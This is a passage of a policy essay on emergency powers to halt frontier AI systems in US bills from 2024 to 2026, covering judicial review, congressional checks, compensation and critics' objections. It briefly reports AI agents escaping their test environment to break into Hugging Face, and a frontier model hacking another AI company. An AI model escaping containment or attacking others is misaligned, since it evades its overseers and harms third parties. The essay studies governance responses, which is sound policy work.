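A cross-reference in section 6(h) mistakenly places the emergency powers in section 11, which covers permit appeals. A halted company might therefore argue that the appeal board can hear its case. A court would more likely treat the number as a drafting error and read it as section 16.

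### Court review of stricter rules

Much of the criticism about judicial review concerns section 6, which covers the agency's rules, such as a lower computing threshold for every developer, rather than emergency orders to stop current work. Chilson, whom thezvi identifies as head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, complained that six paragraphs of the section were an attempt to "route around any potential checks from Congress or the courts". thezvi had at first relied on a summary of the section by Google's Gemini chatbot, and went back to the text after Chilson's complaint.

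None of the quoted paragraphs prevents a court from reviewing a halt order, but they could affect halts indirectly. The emergency trigger depends on the term "major security risk", so more situations would qualify as emergencies if the Administrator broadened its definition by rule.

Section 6(i) would protect any rule that makes a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter. A court could weaken or set aside such a rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would not pose major security risks, or that the Administrator had exceeded their authority. This standard is more demanding than the one used in most civil cases, where a party only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not.

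Suppose a typing error by the agency lowers the benchmark score at which a medium-concern developer must stop training from 80 per cent to 8 per cent. A court could normally set that rule aside as arbitrary. Under section 6(i), however, a developer would have to prove that removing the rule was safe, or that the Administrator had no authority to adopt it. Safety is hard to prove for systems that don't exist yet, and the challenge to authority is doubtful because setting such scores is part of the Administrator's job.

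A commenter on thezvi's post called section 6 "a sort of one-way ratchet" because the agency could tighten its rules almost at will but would have to make findings before loosening them. The commenter also counted at least 50 measures in the bill with no precedent in federal legislation and thought that enacting it would almost certainly do more harm than good.

A different part of the bill supports the ratchet complaint. Each year the Administrator must check whether the thresholds for high-concern systems are adequate and fix any that are not. thezvi noticed that the bill doesn't require the Administrator to relax thresholds that have become unnecessary, and he would add that requirement.

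He is less critical of section 6(i). He wrote that it "doesn't sound awesome", and his first instinct was that a judge would laugh at it. But he found its two exceptions reasonable, noted that it applies only to stricter rules, and assumed that a court would strike down a rule that went too far anyway. That assumption is the weak point in his defence, because the section is meant to make that harder. A better clause would keep a stricter rule in force during a lawsuit but let the judge apply the ordinary standard of review, so that a typing error would not become permanent.

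### Congress and the 20 per cent test

The Congressional Review Act allows Congress to cancel a new agency rule by joint resolution, and it delays major rules for 60 days so that Congress can consider them before they take effect. To skip that delay under section 6(f) of the 2024 bill, the Administrator would have to notify Congress in writing that a major security risk made this necessary. Congress could still cancel the rule afterwards.

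The Congressional Review Act already lets the President waive the delay for reasons such as national security or an imminent threat to health or safety. The bill would let the Administrator do so without the President. thezvi finds this reasonable, partly because he understands that a court could review the claim about risk. He may be mistaken, because the Act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it, and the Administrator would be using that Act. A drafter who wants judges to check the claim should say so explicitly in the bill.

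Section 6(f) also contains the 20 per cent test for whether a reissued rule counts as different from one Congress has rejected. The stated reason is that AI changes so quickly that a new rule may resemble the rejected one without being the same. thezvi accepts that this can happen but agrees with Chilson that the test is indefensible.

Another problem with the test is that the change can go in either direction. If Congress cancelled a rule requiring permits above 10^25 operations, the Administrator could reissue it with a threshold of 8 × 10^24. The new rule would legally count as different even though it would cover more developers than the one Congress rejected.

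thezvi would instead require the agency to flag any new rule that might resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly reject it again or change its mind. But the President can veto a joint resolution, and a President who chose the Administrator might well do so. Congress could need a two-thirds majority in both chambers each time, while the agency would only need to publish another version. The existing ban on reissuing substantially the same rule is therefore worth keeping, and the flag could be added to it.

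Anyone copying the paragraph should also check its citation, because the bill, as thezvi quotes it, cites section 802(b)(2) of title 5 of the United States Code for the ban, which is actually in section 801(b)(2).

The Congressional Review Act would be little help against a halt. An order to one named company is not a rule under the Act, and the Act does not cover the President's own orders. Congress might be able to use the Act against an industry-wide halt that the Administrator imposed alone, because such an order would apply generally, as a rule does.

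### The major questions clause

The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before claiming power over a matter of great economic or political importance. A reader of thezvi's post gave the example of greenhouse gas regulations that the Supreme Court struck down even though Congress had authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate pollution.

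Section 6(g) is meant to supply the authorisation in advance. It declares that Congress intends the agency to reduce major security risks using "any and all of the methods described in this Act", and it authorises the agency to make policy judgements about which safety measures are necessary.

Chilson saw this as part of the attempt to escape outside checks. thezvi agrees that the language should make readers uncomfortable, and he thinks it is meant to give the agency as much freedom as possible until Congress passes another law. He defends it mainly because he doubts Congress could legislate quickly enough to deal with each new threat. He denies that the clause gives officials unlimited power, but concedes that it "pushes in that direction".

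A halt power needs clear authorisation even more than the permit rules do. If an official halted every frontier developer for two months, the developers would almost certainly argue that Congress had not clearly authorised it. The government would have a good answer, because Section 16 names a general moratorium. The section's catch-all for other necessary actions is more vulnerable to this argument, and a general statement of intent may not be enough to authorise them.

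In June 2024, two months after the bill's launch, the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which gave drafters another reason to be specific. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. A drafter should therefore list the measures an official may order and state where the official has a choice, rather than rely on an instruction to interpret the whole Act broadly.

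### The severability clause

If a court found part of the 2024 bill unconstitutional, the severability clause would keep the rest in force unless that would be "counterproductive" for reducing major security risks. Under the clause, courts should also amend the defective part so that it reduces those risks as far as the Constitution permits.

Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, said the clause almost literally declares that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". This is unfair, because the text explicitly keeps any amendment within constitutional limits. thezvi also disliked the clause at first but came to think it was good law. He pointed out that it is weaker than a standard severability clause in one way, because a court could strike down more of the Act if leaving the rest in place would increase the danger.

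He also liked letting courts repair a defective provision. His example was the 2012 Affordable Care Act case, in which the Supreme Court upheld the health insurance requirement as a tax. He argued that if the Court had decided the requirement was not a tax, a clause like this one could have let the justices turn it into one. He added that he might be misunderstanding the law.

Mittelsteadt has a stronger case against this part of the clause than his summary suggests. Federal judges usually refuse to rewrite statutes because that is Congress's job, and they may refuse even if Congress invites them to. A drafter can get the same benefit by writing the fallback into the bill. For example, a clause that lets marshals enter a data centre without a warrant could require them to get one if a court finds warrantless entry unconstitutional. The judge would then only have to apply words Congress had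 already approved.

### Seventy-two hours to reach a judge

Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order takes effect immediately but lapses after 72 hours unless the government has asked a court to extend it. If the government files in time, the order stays in force during the court's expedited review.

The order would also lapse if the court failed to rule within a fixed period, whose length ARI leaves to the drafter. Five days might be too short for a judge to understand the test results, and an order against a dangerous system could lapse because the court was busy. Sixty days would be a long time for a company to stay halted without a ruling. About two weeks would give both sides time to bring in experts.

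To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because in administrative law substantial evidence means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the judge would have decided differently. In the example of the leaked test questions, the official's results would probably satisfy the judge in the first week, since nobody would discover the leak until the third. ARI would allow an ordinary appeal, but appeals courts generally look only at the evidence that was before the first judge. The statute should also let the company return to the first judge with new evidence.

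### A hearing before any court

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the first review is an expedited hearing inside the Commerce Department, before the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses. The Secretary must give the company all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the burden of justifying the order, but the Act does not define "adequate", so the Secretary's own department would decide how much evidence is enough.

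The right to see the evidence is the best feature of the hearing. A company's engineers know what is in their training data, so they may be the first to notice that it included the government's test questions. But the Act makes no exception for classified information. If a warning came from an informant in a foreign intelligence service, the Secretary would have to reveal the warning to the company or issue the order without relying on it. Letting lawyers with security clearances see such evidence on the company's behalf would avoid that choice.

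No court can review or pause a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The only exception is for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A company that thought the Secretary had halted its model to punish it for criticising the President might not qualify for this exception, because it would be objecting to one use of the power rather than the power itself. This is a serious omission, given the concern that a president could use safety powers to settle other disputes.

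The rule also has a loophole, because a provisional order never becomes open to ordinary review if the Secretary never issues a final order. A Secretary with weak evidence could stop a company for 45 days, let the order lapse, and avoid explaining it to a judge. An executive who wilfully disobeyed the order could face up to 10 years in prison. The Act should let a judge pause a provisional order that has no reasonable basis, and should allow a company to challenge one after it lapses.

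Once the Secretary issues a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days but has no deadline for ruling. The order remains in force unless the judge pauses it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, the judge mainly checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation. The losing side has 30 days to appeal.

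A final order lasts only 90 days, so the Secretary might renew it before the district court has ruled. The Act treats each renewal as a new final order for review, and the company may have to challenge the new finding as well. Requiring the court to decide within 45 days would usually give the company a ruling before the first renewal.

Under the Act, if an official bypasses section 8 and restricts a model, the developer can ask the same court to block the restriction without waiting for a final order. This applies only if the danger was a substantial reason for the restriction. An official who limited access to a model under export control law and gave a different reason could argue that section 8 did not apply.

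### Straight to the appeals court

The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company earlier access to a judge. Under the U.S. House text, the company can petition the federal appeals court in Washington at any time in the first 60 days. It may also ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, but the text doesn't require this before going to court. This matters because the company has only 48 hours to request reconsideration. If an order came on Friday evening, the deadline would be Sunday evening, possibly before the company's lawyers had spoken to the engineers.

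The Act sets no standard of review and no timetable for the court. Judges would probably apply the ordinary test for arbitrary or unlawful agency action. The Act does not address whether a court can suspend a halt order during the case, but appeals courts generally have that power.

Appeals courts usually work from the agency's written record and don't hear witnesses. Because the Act doesn't require the Secretary to give the company written reasons, the judges might receive an order, a few test logs and little explanation of why the logs justified the order. Requiring a short statement of reasons within two days of the order would help the judges without delaying the shutdown.

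| Text | First review | Earliest ordinary court review | What the reviewer asks | Order in force meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 bill | None in thezvi's summary | Under general law, with no set timetable | Depends on who signed the order | Yes, unless a court pauses it |
| ARI's blueprint | A court, at the government's request within 72 hours | Within days | Is there substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm? | Yes, for a fixed period |
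| FRONTIER Act | A hearing inside the Commerce Department | After a final order | Department: is the evidence adequate? Court: was the order arbitrary or unlawful? | Yes, unless a court pauses a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Optional reconsideration by the Secretary | Immediately | No standard in the text | Yes, unless a court pauses it |

ARI's approach is the best starting point, because the government has to organise its evidence within three days and a company can get a hearing without suing. A drafter could add the FRONTIER Act's right to see that evidence. The order should stay in force until the judge rules, since an escaped system could do great damage if the order were wrongly paused.

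### What Congress learns and what it can do

The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to send each emergency order to four congressional committees within three days, with the reasons and any technical assessment. If the Secretary gave the company no chance to fix the problem first, the committees also receive the written explanation for that decision. They must be told within seven days of an order ending or a court changing it, and they receive a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional ones, so the public might never see the reasons for a 45-day halt.

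The AI Kill Switch Act also requires a report to Congress after an order, describing the incident, the measures and the company. It sets no deadline, so the Secretary could send the report months later. The 2024 bill would have the agency report statistics to Congress every year, which would help in judging its general performance but would come too late to affect most halts.

None of these reports gives a committee the power to cancel an order. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has generally had to pass a law to overturn an executive decision, and the President can veto it. Committees can still call the Secretary to testify, which may discourage a badly reasoned order, but a determined Secretary can ignore their criticism.

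Congress has more influence over a power that expires unless Congress votes to continue it. The 2024 bill applies this rule to emergencies lasting more than a year. ARI would apply it to its whole scheme, which would expire after nine years unless Congress reauthorised it. Nine years is a long time in AI, and Congress would have no regular opportunity to consider a particular halt. A drafter who wants Congress to consider individual halts also needs to set a time limit on each emergency.

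### Compensation for innocent parties

Overturning an order does not repay the company for what it lost while the order was in force. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each and cannot use them for anything else during a halt. The halt would cost it $2.4 million a day in rent alone, or $108 million over 45 days. Its customers might lose money too, even if they had nothing to do with the danger.

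The Center for AI Policy's announcement of the 2025 bill lists "provisions for compensating innocent parties" among the emergency powers. It does not define an innocent party, say which losses qualify or name who would decide a claim. The Center's overview of the bill mentions emergency powers but not compensation. The announcement is therefore evidence that the Center accepted the principle of compensation, but the terms of any clause would have to come from the bill itself.

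The word "innocent" could cover several kinds of claimant:

- A developer that followed every rule, and whose system turned out to be harmless. The developer with the leaked test questions is an example.
- A customer that depended on the halted system, such as a hospital that had to pay for emergency staff when its scheduling software went offline.
- A bystander whose property the government damaged. In the Friday evening example, this might be a firm that lost its own files when officials deleted escaped copies from its servers.

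A bystander has the strongest claim to compensation, because it neither created the danger nor chose to rely on the system. The developer's claim is harder to judge. Its system may have been harmless, but its poor record-keeping may have made the government's mistake more likely. A statute could allow compensation for a developer only if a reviewer finds that the order lacked adequate evidence and that the developer had not broken any rule or withheld information.

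Constitutional law leaves it unclear when the government would have to compensate a developer for a halt. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, which might cover computers it seizes and keeps. A temporary ban on using property is less likely to count as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer that lost 45 days of training would probably need a compensation statute to be confident of payment.

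Compensation could also change how companies and officials act during an emergency. A company that expects to be paid if the agency halts it by honest mistake has less reason to fight the order or delay access to its logs. But if the agency pays from its own budget, an Administrator might hesitate to halt a large company, whose losses could exceed the agency's annual funding. Payments should therefore come from a separate appropriation. The official who signed the order should not decide the claims, since every payment could look like an admission of error. The Court of Federal Claims, which already hears most large money claims against the government, would be a better choice.

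A drafter also has to decide which losses the bill will cover. Rent, wages and repair bills are fairly easy to prove, but lost profits are harder because a developer could claim that its halted model would have won the whole market. Limiting payment to direct costs would leave some innocent companies worse off, but it would prevent multibillion-dollar claims based on disputed forecasts.

No other text has an equivalent compensation provision. thezvi's summary of the 2024 bill doesn't mention compensation, and neither does ARI's description of its emergency power. Neither section 8 of the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act provides for it.

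The FRONTIER Act could leave its private auditors open to lawsuits over false alarms. It gives licensed auditors broad immunity from lawsuits over losses caused when a catastrophic risk materialises. If an auditor wrongly reported an imminent danger and the Secretary halted the model, the company could argue that the immunity did not apply because no catastrophe had occurred. Fear of such a lawsuit might lead an auditor to wait for more evidence before alerting the Secretary. Extending the immunity to good-faith referrals would remove that worry, and public compensation would give the company another way to recover its losses.

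## How the 2024 bill's emergency powers were received

Some public critics of the 2024 bill thought the government should not have emergency halt powers at all, and others thought the draft was so ambitious that it would set back AI regulation. These were larger objections than the lack of compensation for a mistaken halt. The bill's defenders replied that a president would stop a dangerous AI project in a crisis whether or not Congress had written rules for doing so.

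### The charge of dictatorship

Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, called the emergency powers "dictatorial" in Reason. He links the people behind the bill to longtermism, which he describes as giving each potential future life about the same weight as a life today. On that view, human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it could justify almost any measure to prevent it. He argues that an Administrator who reasoned this way might halt the whole industry over a one-in-a-million risk and sincerely believe it was right.

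This is a good reason to state in the trigger how likely the harm must be, because the bill's phrase "imminent major security risk" requires that the harm be expected soon but sets no minimum probability. It is a weaker reason to reject the power altogether, because the President would choose the Administrator and could choose someone with quite different beliefs.

Chilson also argues that, whatever the Administrator believes, Congress would have less control over the agency's budget because the agency would be funded by its own fines and fees. Cutting an agency's budget is one of the simplest ways for Congress to restrain it, so an Administrator who misused halt orders would have less to fear.

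Other parts of the article rely on guilt by association. Chilson cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's aim of shutting down frontier AI worldwide, its founder's call to bomb "rogue" data centres, and Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency scams, none of which affects what section 16 would allow an official to do.

In his reply, Green-Lowe called the article "deeply misleading" and defended the time limit as "a reasonable precaution for true AI emergencies". He disputed how long a halt could last, but not the claims that officials could seize equipment, remove people from buildings and direct federal officers. His letter was short, but those claims were probably the most likely to alarm Reason's readers.

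### Prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" when it launched, as thezvi reports. A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The standard example is an order that stops a newspaper from printing a story. American courts rarely allow such orders.

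thezvi's response was mostly about the critic. He guessed that Duffield worked for Cato or Reason, and complained that such commentators "cry wolf all the time". He wanted someone who could explain which bills a court would reject outright and which would probably survive. That is a fair request, but it doesn't answer the question Duffield raised, which is whether building or releasing an AI system counts as speech.

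*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, discusses the same question in connection with export controls. Courts have held that source code can be protected expression, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software. The survey suggests that the government may have a stronger case for restricting model weights, because weights are instructions to a computer that humans can't read. It also cites a dispute over design files for 3D-printed guns, in which a federal appeals court refused to block restrictions on publishing the files. The survey describes the law as very uncertain.

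Duffield was attacking the whole permit system, and his objection is weaker against some emergency orders than others. An order to shut down a training run stops computation but leaves the engineers free to write about their work. An order not to publish model weights is closer to the encryption cases. An order forbidding researchers to publish a paper about a training method would be very close to the newspaper example. Section 16's power to stop "actions related to frontier AI", in thezvi's paraphrase, might be broad enough to allow such an order.

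A drafter can reduce the constitutional risk by stating that an emergency order cannot forbid publishing research or commentary. Orders against publishing weights should also go to a judge within days, since courts are more willing to tolerate a brief restraint when they can review it quickly.

### Whether the bill would harm its own cause

Jeremiah Johnson, another critic whom thezvi quotes, thought the bill was terrible and incompetent and would only hurt the cause of regulating AI. Chilson made a similar prediction on social media, where he called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career and said it should "SLAM the Overton window shut". The Overton window is the range of policies that mainstream politicians will consider. Robins, who supported the bill, hoped it would move the window in the opposite direction.

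thezvi suspected that Johnson was trying to make the prediction come true by repeating it. He observed that Democrats and Republicans constantly say this kind of thing about each other, and he expected to hear it about every AI bill, however good.

The commenter who counted about 50 untried measures in the bill made a more careful version of the criticism. This commenter thought many of the ideas were interesting and worth proposing, but objected to enacting them all at once. The commenter compared the bill to a baking recipe, saying that a cook who changes one or two ingredients can learn what each change does, but one who invents the whole recipe without experience will probably get "a soggy mess" and learn nothing about any ingredient.

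The 2024 bill's halt power depends on its new registration system and hardware registry. If a court suspended the registry a month after enactment, the halt power would remain in force but would be harder to use. Both House bills of 2026 avoid some of this risk by creating an emergency power without a permit system.

Another reader of thezvi's post defended the bill's ambition, arguing that Congress might not pass it in ordinary times, but that after a disaster the Center would have a serious bill ready. A weaker draft, the reader added, would have made the group no different from other lobbyists. But the Center had closed by the time Congress became interested in emergency powers in 2026, and legislators wrote their own bills. It is hard to know whether their staff borrowed from the Center's bill, because the Center had told congressional offices they could use its text without credit.

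Johnson and Chilson seem to have been wrong that the bill would discredit the idea for long, since members of both parties sponsored bills with emergency powers two years later. The Center's draft may not have helped, however. Bullock attributes the change in the debate to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the AI Kill Switch Act appeared days after a frontier model hacked another AI company.

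### The argument for writing the power down

thezvi developed Green-Lowe's call for rapid intervention into a more detailed argument. He asked critics to imagine a President who believes that an AI system poses an imminent threat to human existence, and to say what they would want that President to do. "Ask for Congress to pass a law?" he wrote.

thezvi thinks Congress would be too slow to stop a dangerous AI system, and that no sensible person would want the President to let it keep running. He concludes that the President would stop it by whatever means were available, and that Congress can only choose whether this happens under rules written in advance. He dislikes states of emergency, but says he hates them more "when you do it anyway and call it something else".

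One of his readers wondered whether, in a real emergency, the government might fire missiles at Google's data centres and argue about the legality afterwards. The example is extreme, but if the law lets an official order a company to shut down its machines, the official has less reason to use force.

The argument depends partly on what the President can already do, and thezvi admitted he was confused about which emergency powers exist in practice. If existing law already provides a suitable power, a new one may only add to the danger of abuse. Otherwise, a President facing a real emergency would have to stretch a law meant for something else or break the law.

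### What existing law allowed in 2024

Three months after the bill's launch, Bullock and colleagues examined whether the federal government could track and license frontier AI without new legislation, and their short answer was no. They were studying permanent oversight rather than emergency halts, but a President might use many of the same laws in a crisis.

| Existing authority | Possible use in an AI emergency | Main weakness |
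|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | Require a licence before a company gives foreigners access to a system | Generally do not cover purely domestic work or published software |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transactions that involve a foreign country or national | The threat must come largely from outside the United States |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, or direct chips elsewhere | No President has used it this way |
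| Communications Act of 1934, section 606(c) | Seize or close certain electronic devices | Untested, and may not cover some data centres |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and perhaps obtain deletion of a model | Works case by case, and the agency has little experience with national security risks |
| Conditions on federal funding | Forbid contractors to release a model without a safety review | A company can avoid the conditions by refusing the money |

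Export controls are the closest of these to an emergency halt order. The regulations define an export broadly enough to include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the system, can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a company that a particular activity now needs a licence, without first consulting the public. It sent Nvidia such a letter on 26 August 2022, and the new restriction on selling certain chips to China and Russia took effect immediately.

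The regulations also restrict how Americans may support certain activities, including the development of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. "Support" covers any service that a person knows may assist the activity. The government might use this rule against a developer whose system was helping someone build a weapon, but it would be much less useful against a system that was simply out of control.

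The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that lets the President influence private industry for national defence. The survey describes a theoretical and "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I, in which the government would order unsafe developers to prioritise work other than frontier models. Officials used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic to make companies produce masks and ventilators, but they have not used its power to allocate materials and facilities since the Cold War. When the survey appeared, Congress had authorised the Act only until September 2025, so a drafter who wants to rely on it would need to check its current status.

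Section 606(c) seems more promising because it allows the President to close or take control of devices in a national emergency. It covers only devices that can emit electromagnetic radiation within a certain range and are suitable for use as a navigational aid more than five miles away. Many modern computers arguably meet this description, but a data centre that sends its data through optical cables might not. The government would be asking a court to apply a law about radio equipment to an AI training run, with no precedent to cite.

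The Federal Trade Commission has persuaded companies to delete models they built with illegally collected data, which shows that American law can sometimes reach the model itself. But those cases ended in settlements, and negotiating one is not a practical way to stop a system that is spreading.

None of these laws works well in the Friday evening example if the company and its staff are American. An export restriction could cut off foreign users but would not stop the training run. The emergency began inside the United States, so the economic powers law probably would not apply. The President could try the Defense Production Act or section 606(c), but the company could argue strongly that Congress never intended either for this purpose. So thezvi was right that there is a gap, at least for systems that a company is still training or using only inside the United States.

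### A halt without a halt clause

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, it showed how much the government could do with export controls. Bullock objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise, relied on legal powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. He takes no position on whether the decision was wise, which depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was.

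Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the order expressly said that it created no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance requirement for new models. Within two weeks, his administration had imposed what Bullock calls "a de facto licensing regime".

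This is good evidence for thezvi's prediction that a government without a suitable power will improvise one. It also shows a drawback of improvising, since a law about foreign access gave officials no obvious way to order a narrow fix for a particular vulnerability.

The episode weakens a different claim for the Center's bills. When the Center released its 2025 bill, Green-Lowe said that under current law "private companies can deploy any AI model regardless of the danger." The survey had already identified ways the government might restrict a release, and in 2026 officials used one of them. The stronger case for a new statute is that the existing powers fit the problem poorly and offer companies little protection.

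### Whether written limits would hold

A written emergency power restrains a President only if it replaces the powers the President would otherwise improvise, and nothing in the published readings of the 2024 bill suggests that section 16 would do so. If a halt under the bill expired and Congress refused to extend it, the President could still try to keep the system offline with export controls, so the company would face two sources of emergency power instead of one.

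The FRONTIER Act deals with this by barring the use of other laws for the same purpose. That bar would conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both, unless the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to section 8. A drafter who accepts thezvi's argument should include a similar clause, because the promised limits are easy to avoid without one.

Critics can also point to other written emergency powers as evidence that a convenient power can become routine. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2021 count in which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that Presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act.

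Emergencies can also last a long time. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud computing companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some of those customers' AI training. The rule relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015. Checking customers' identities may be sensible, but Congress had almost nine years to legislate for it.

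The 2024 bill's one-year limit is, on thezvi's reading, stricter than the National Emergencies Act, which lets a President continue an emergency beyond a year by publishing a renewal notice, without a vote in Congress. The limit is an important protection and deserves more attention than either side gave it in 2024.

### From the 2024 bill to the 2025 revision

The bill still had no congressional sponsor when Chilson wrote his article in mid-2024. On 24 July, about two weeks after Green-Lowe's reply, the Center for AI Policy published a much smaller programme, *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), which offered three "consensus-driven" proposals, on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

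The Center explained that Congress had a short calendar that year and that the coming election made major legislation harder to pass. It did not mention the criticism of its bill. The emergency preparedness proposal called for planning for current and future AI threats, not for a power to stop a system. Still, officials could learn from a plan whom to call and which experts to consult, and anyone holding a halt power would need to know both.

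The Center for AI Policy also supported bills written by others. It endorsed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a federal centre to research and evaluate the safety of AI systems. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the other supporters, and records that the full committee passed the bill on 11 September. The same day, the Center urged House leaders to bring the committee's AI bills to a vote. Large developers were evidently willing to support more federal testing, but their endorsement gives little indication of whether they would have accepted a federal power to act on the results.

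In October the Center commented on a Commerce Department proposal to make developers report on advanced models and large computing clusters. It supported the requirements but asked Congress to authorise them explicitly, just as it wanted Congress to write emergency powers into law. Bullock and colleagues had noted that an earlier version of the reporting scheme stretched the Defense Production Act, which officials had mostly used for one-off surveys of particular industries.

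The narrower 2025 bill reintroduced the emergency powers. Some of its changes address problems critics identified, although the Center did not say in its announcement that the criticism prompted them.

| Criticism of the 2024 bill | What the 2025 announcement describes | How well it answers the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| It covers too many kinds of AI (Chilson) | Exemptions for narrow AI and for developers who spend less than $1 billion on training | Well |
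| Officials have too much discretion over permits (thezvi) | Private auditors assess safeguards before deployment | Partly, since the agency can demand more safeguards |
| The emergency powers are dictatorial (Chilson) | "Specific procedures" for intervention, and compensation for innocent parties | Depends on what the procedures are |
| The permit system is a prior restraint (Duffield) | Developers still need permits to deploy frontier systems | Not at all |
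| A new agency would take too long to build (the reader thezvi consulted) | A new federal office called the Frontier AI Administration | Poorly, unless the office sits inside an existing department |
| The bill tries too many new things at once (commenter) | Permits, hardware rules, liability reform and emergency powers all remain | Only slightly |

The narrower scope is the most substantial concession. Chilson had warned about a regulator whose reach extended "from weather forecasting to weapons", and a weather model would clearly fall outside the 2025 bill. But his main complaint about the emergency powers was how much officials could do to the companies the bill covered, and exempting small developers would not limit what officials could do to a large one.

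### Opinion in 2026

By the summer of 2026, some members of Congress were making an argument very close to thezvi's. Lieu said in an article on his office's website that the federal government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, presented the bill as a way to keep people in control of AI while allowing innovation. Neither man sought the full permit system the Center wanted, at least in this bill, and separating the emergency power from that system probably made the power easier to support.

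In 2024, the loudest complaint about the Center's bill was that it would let officials stop too much. Some safety advocates later thought the new federal bills were too cautious. ARI included an emergency power in its August blueprint, and *Congress moves at tech pace* complained that the FRONTIER Act would let the government learn about many incidents but stop only the largest.

The Great American AI Act, the June draft, had no halt power. Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but that Congress should not pass it as written because it would override too many state laws. He wanted narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers.

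One weakness he identified helps explain why a halt power might be needed. The June draft required a developer to hire an auditor and provide access to its records, but did not clearly require the developer to act if the auditor found its safeguards inadequate. An emergency power would let the government act in the worst of these cases. For less urgent failures, the government would still need an ordinary power to make the developer fix the problem.

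Bullock also argues that the government should build expertise early, because serious intervention may be needed within ten years, and possibly within two, and an agency can't learn complex technical work in a few days or months. This is a strong argument against waiting for a disaster before passing an emergency clause. Congress could pass the clause in a week, but the official who received the power would have no experts to judge whether a company's explanation was true.

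Bullock is less confident about the people who would use the new powers. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, and Bullock saw no public sign that Lutnick's views had changed after Mythos. The FRONTIER Act would give its halt power to the Secretary of Commerce, so Robins's worry in 2024 about officials who do not believe in the task also applies to the newer bill. Bullock says it may still be worth creating the legal structure so that it is available if the administration's attitude changes.

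Opinion among free-market groups is harder to judge, because much of what they published that summer was about the June draft. The Cato Institute said it expected to look more closely at the draft's implications for free expression, so Duffield's objection could easily return if Congress took up a halt power. But Cato's criticism of the government's treatment of Anthropic was that companies could not know the requirements in advance. A statute with clear conditions would partly address that complaint, even if Cato disliked the power itself.

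American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* asked whether transparency and accountability would be enough to govern the risks of frontier AI, a question that supporters of emergency powers could also ask. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a statement that called the draft act "a giveaway to the AI industry" at the expense of American workers. People who distrust AI companies this much might welcome a power to stop them, but the statement was about the draft's limits on state laws, so it does not establish that they would.

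Developers were also proposing federal rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for a national framework on 2 June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through the blueprint provision by provision. A company can support national rules without accepting a government power to halt its systems. Drafters can tell where a developer stands on that power by checking whether its proposal would let the government block a release or withdraw a model already in use.

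The most direct business concern about an emergency clause was its effect on developers' customers. TechRepublic warned that the AI Kill Switch Act raised questions about continuity for companies that rely on frontier models. A bank that had built its fraud checks around one model would be as exposed as the hospital that relies on AI scheduling. This objection is more practical than the charge of dictatorship, and a drafter can do more to address it. The statute could require developers to tell business customers in advance which services a halt would stop, so that those customers could arrange substitutes.

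## The clauses applied to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach is similar enough to the Friday evening example to test the emergency clauses against real events. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, so an order under any of these clauses could only have prevented a repeat.

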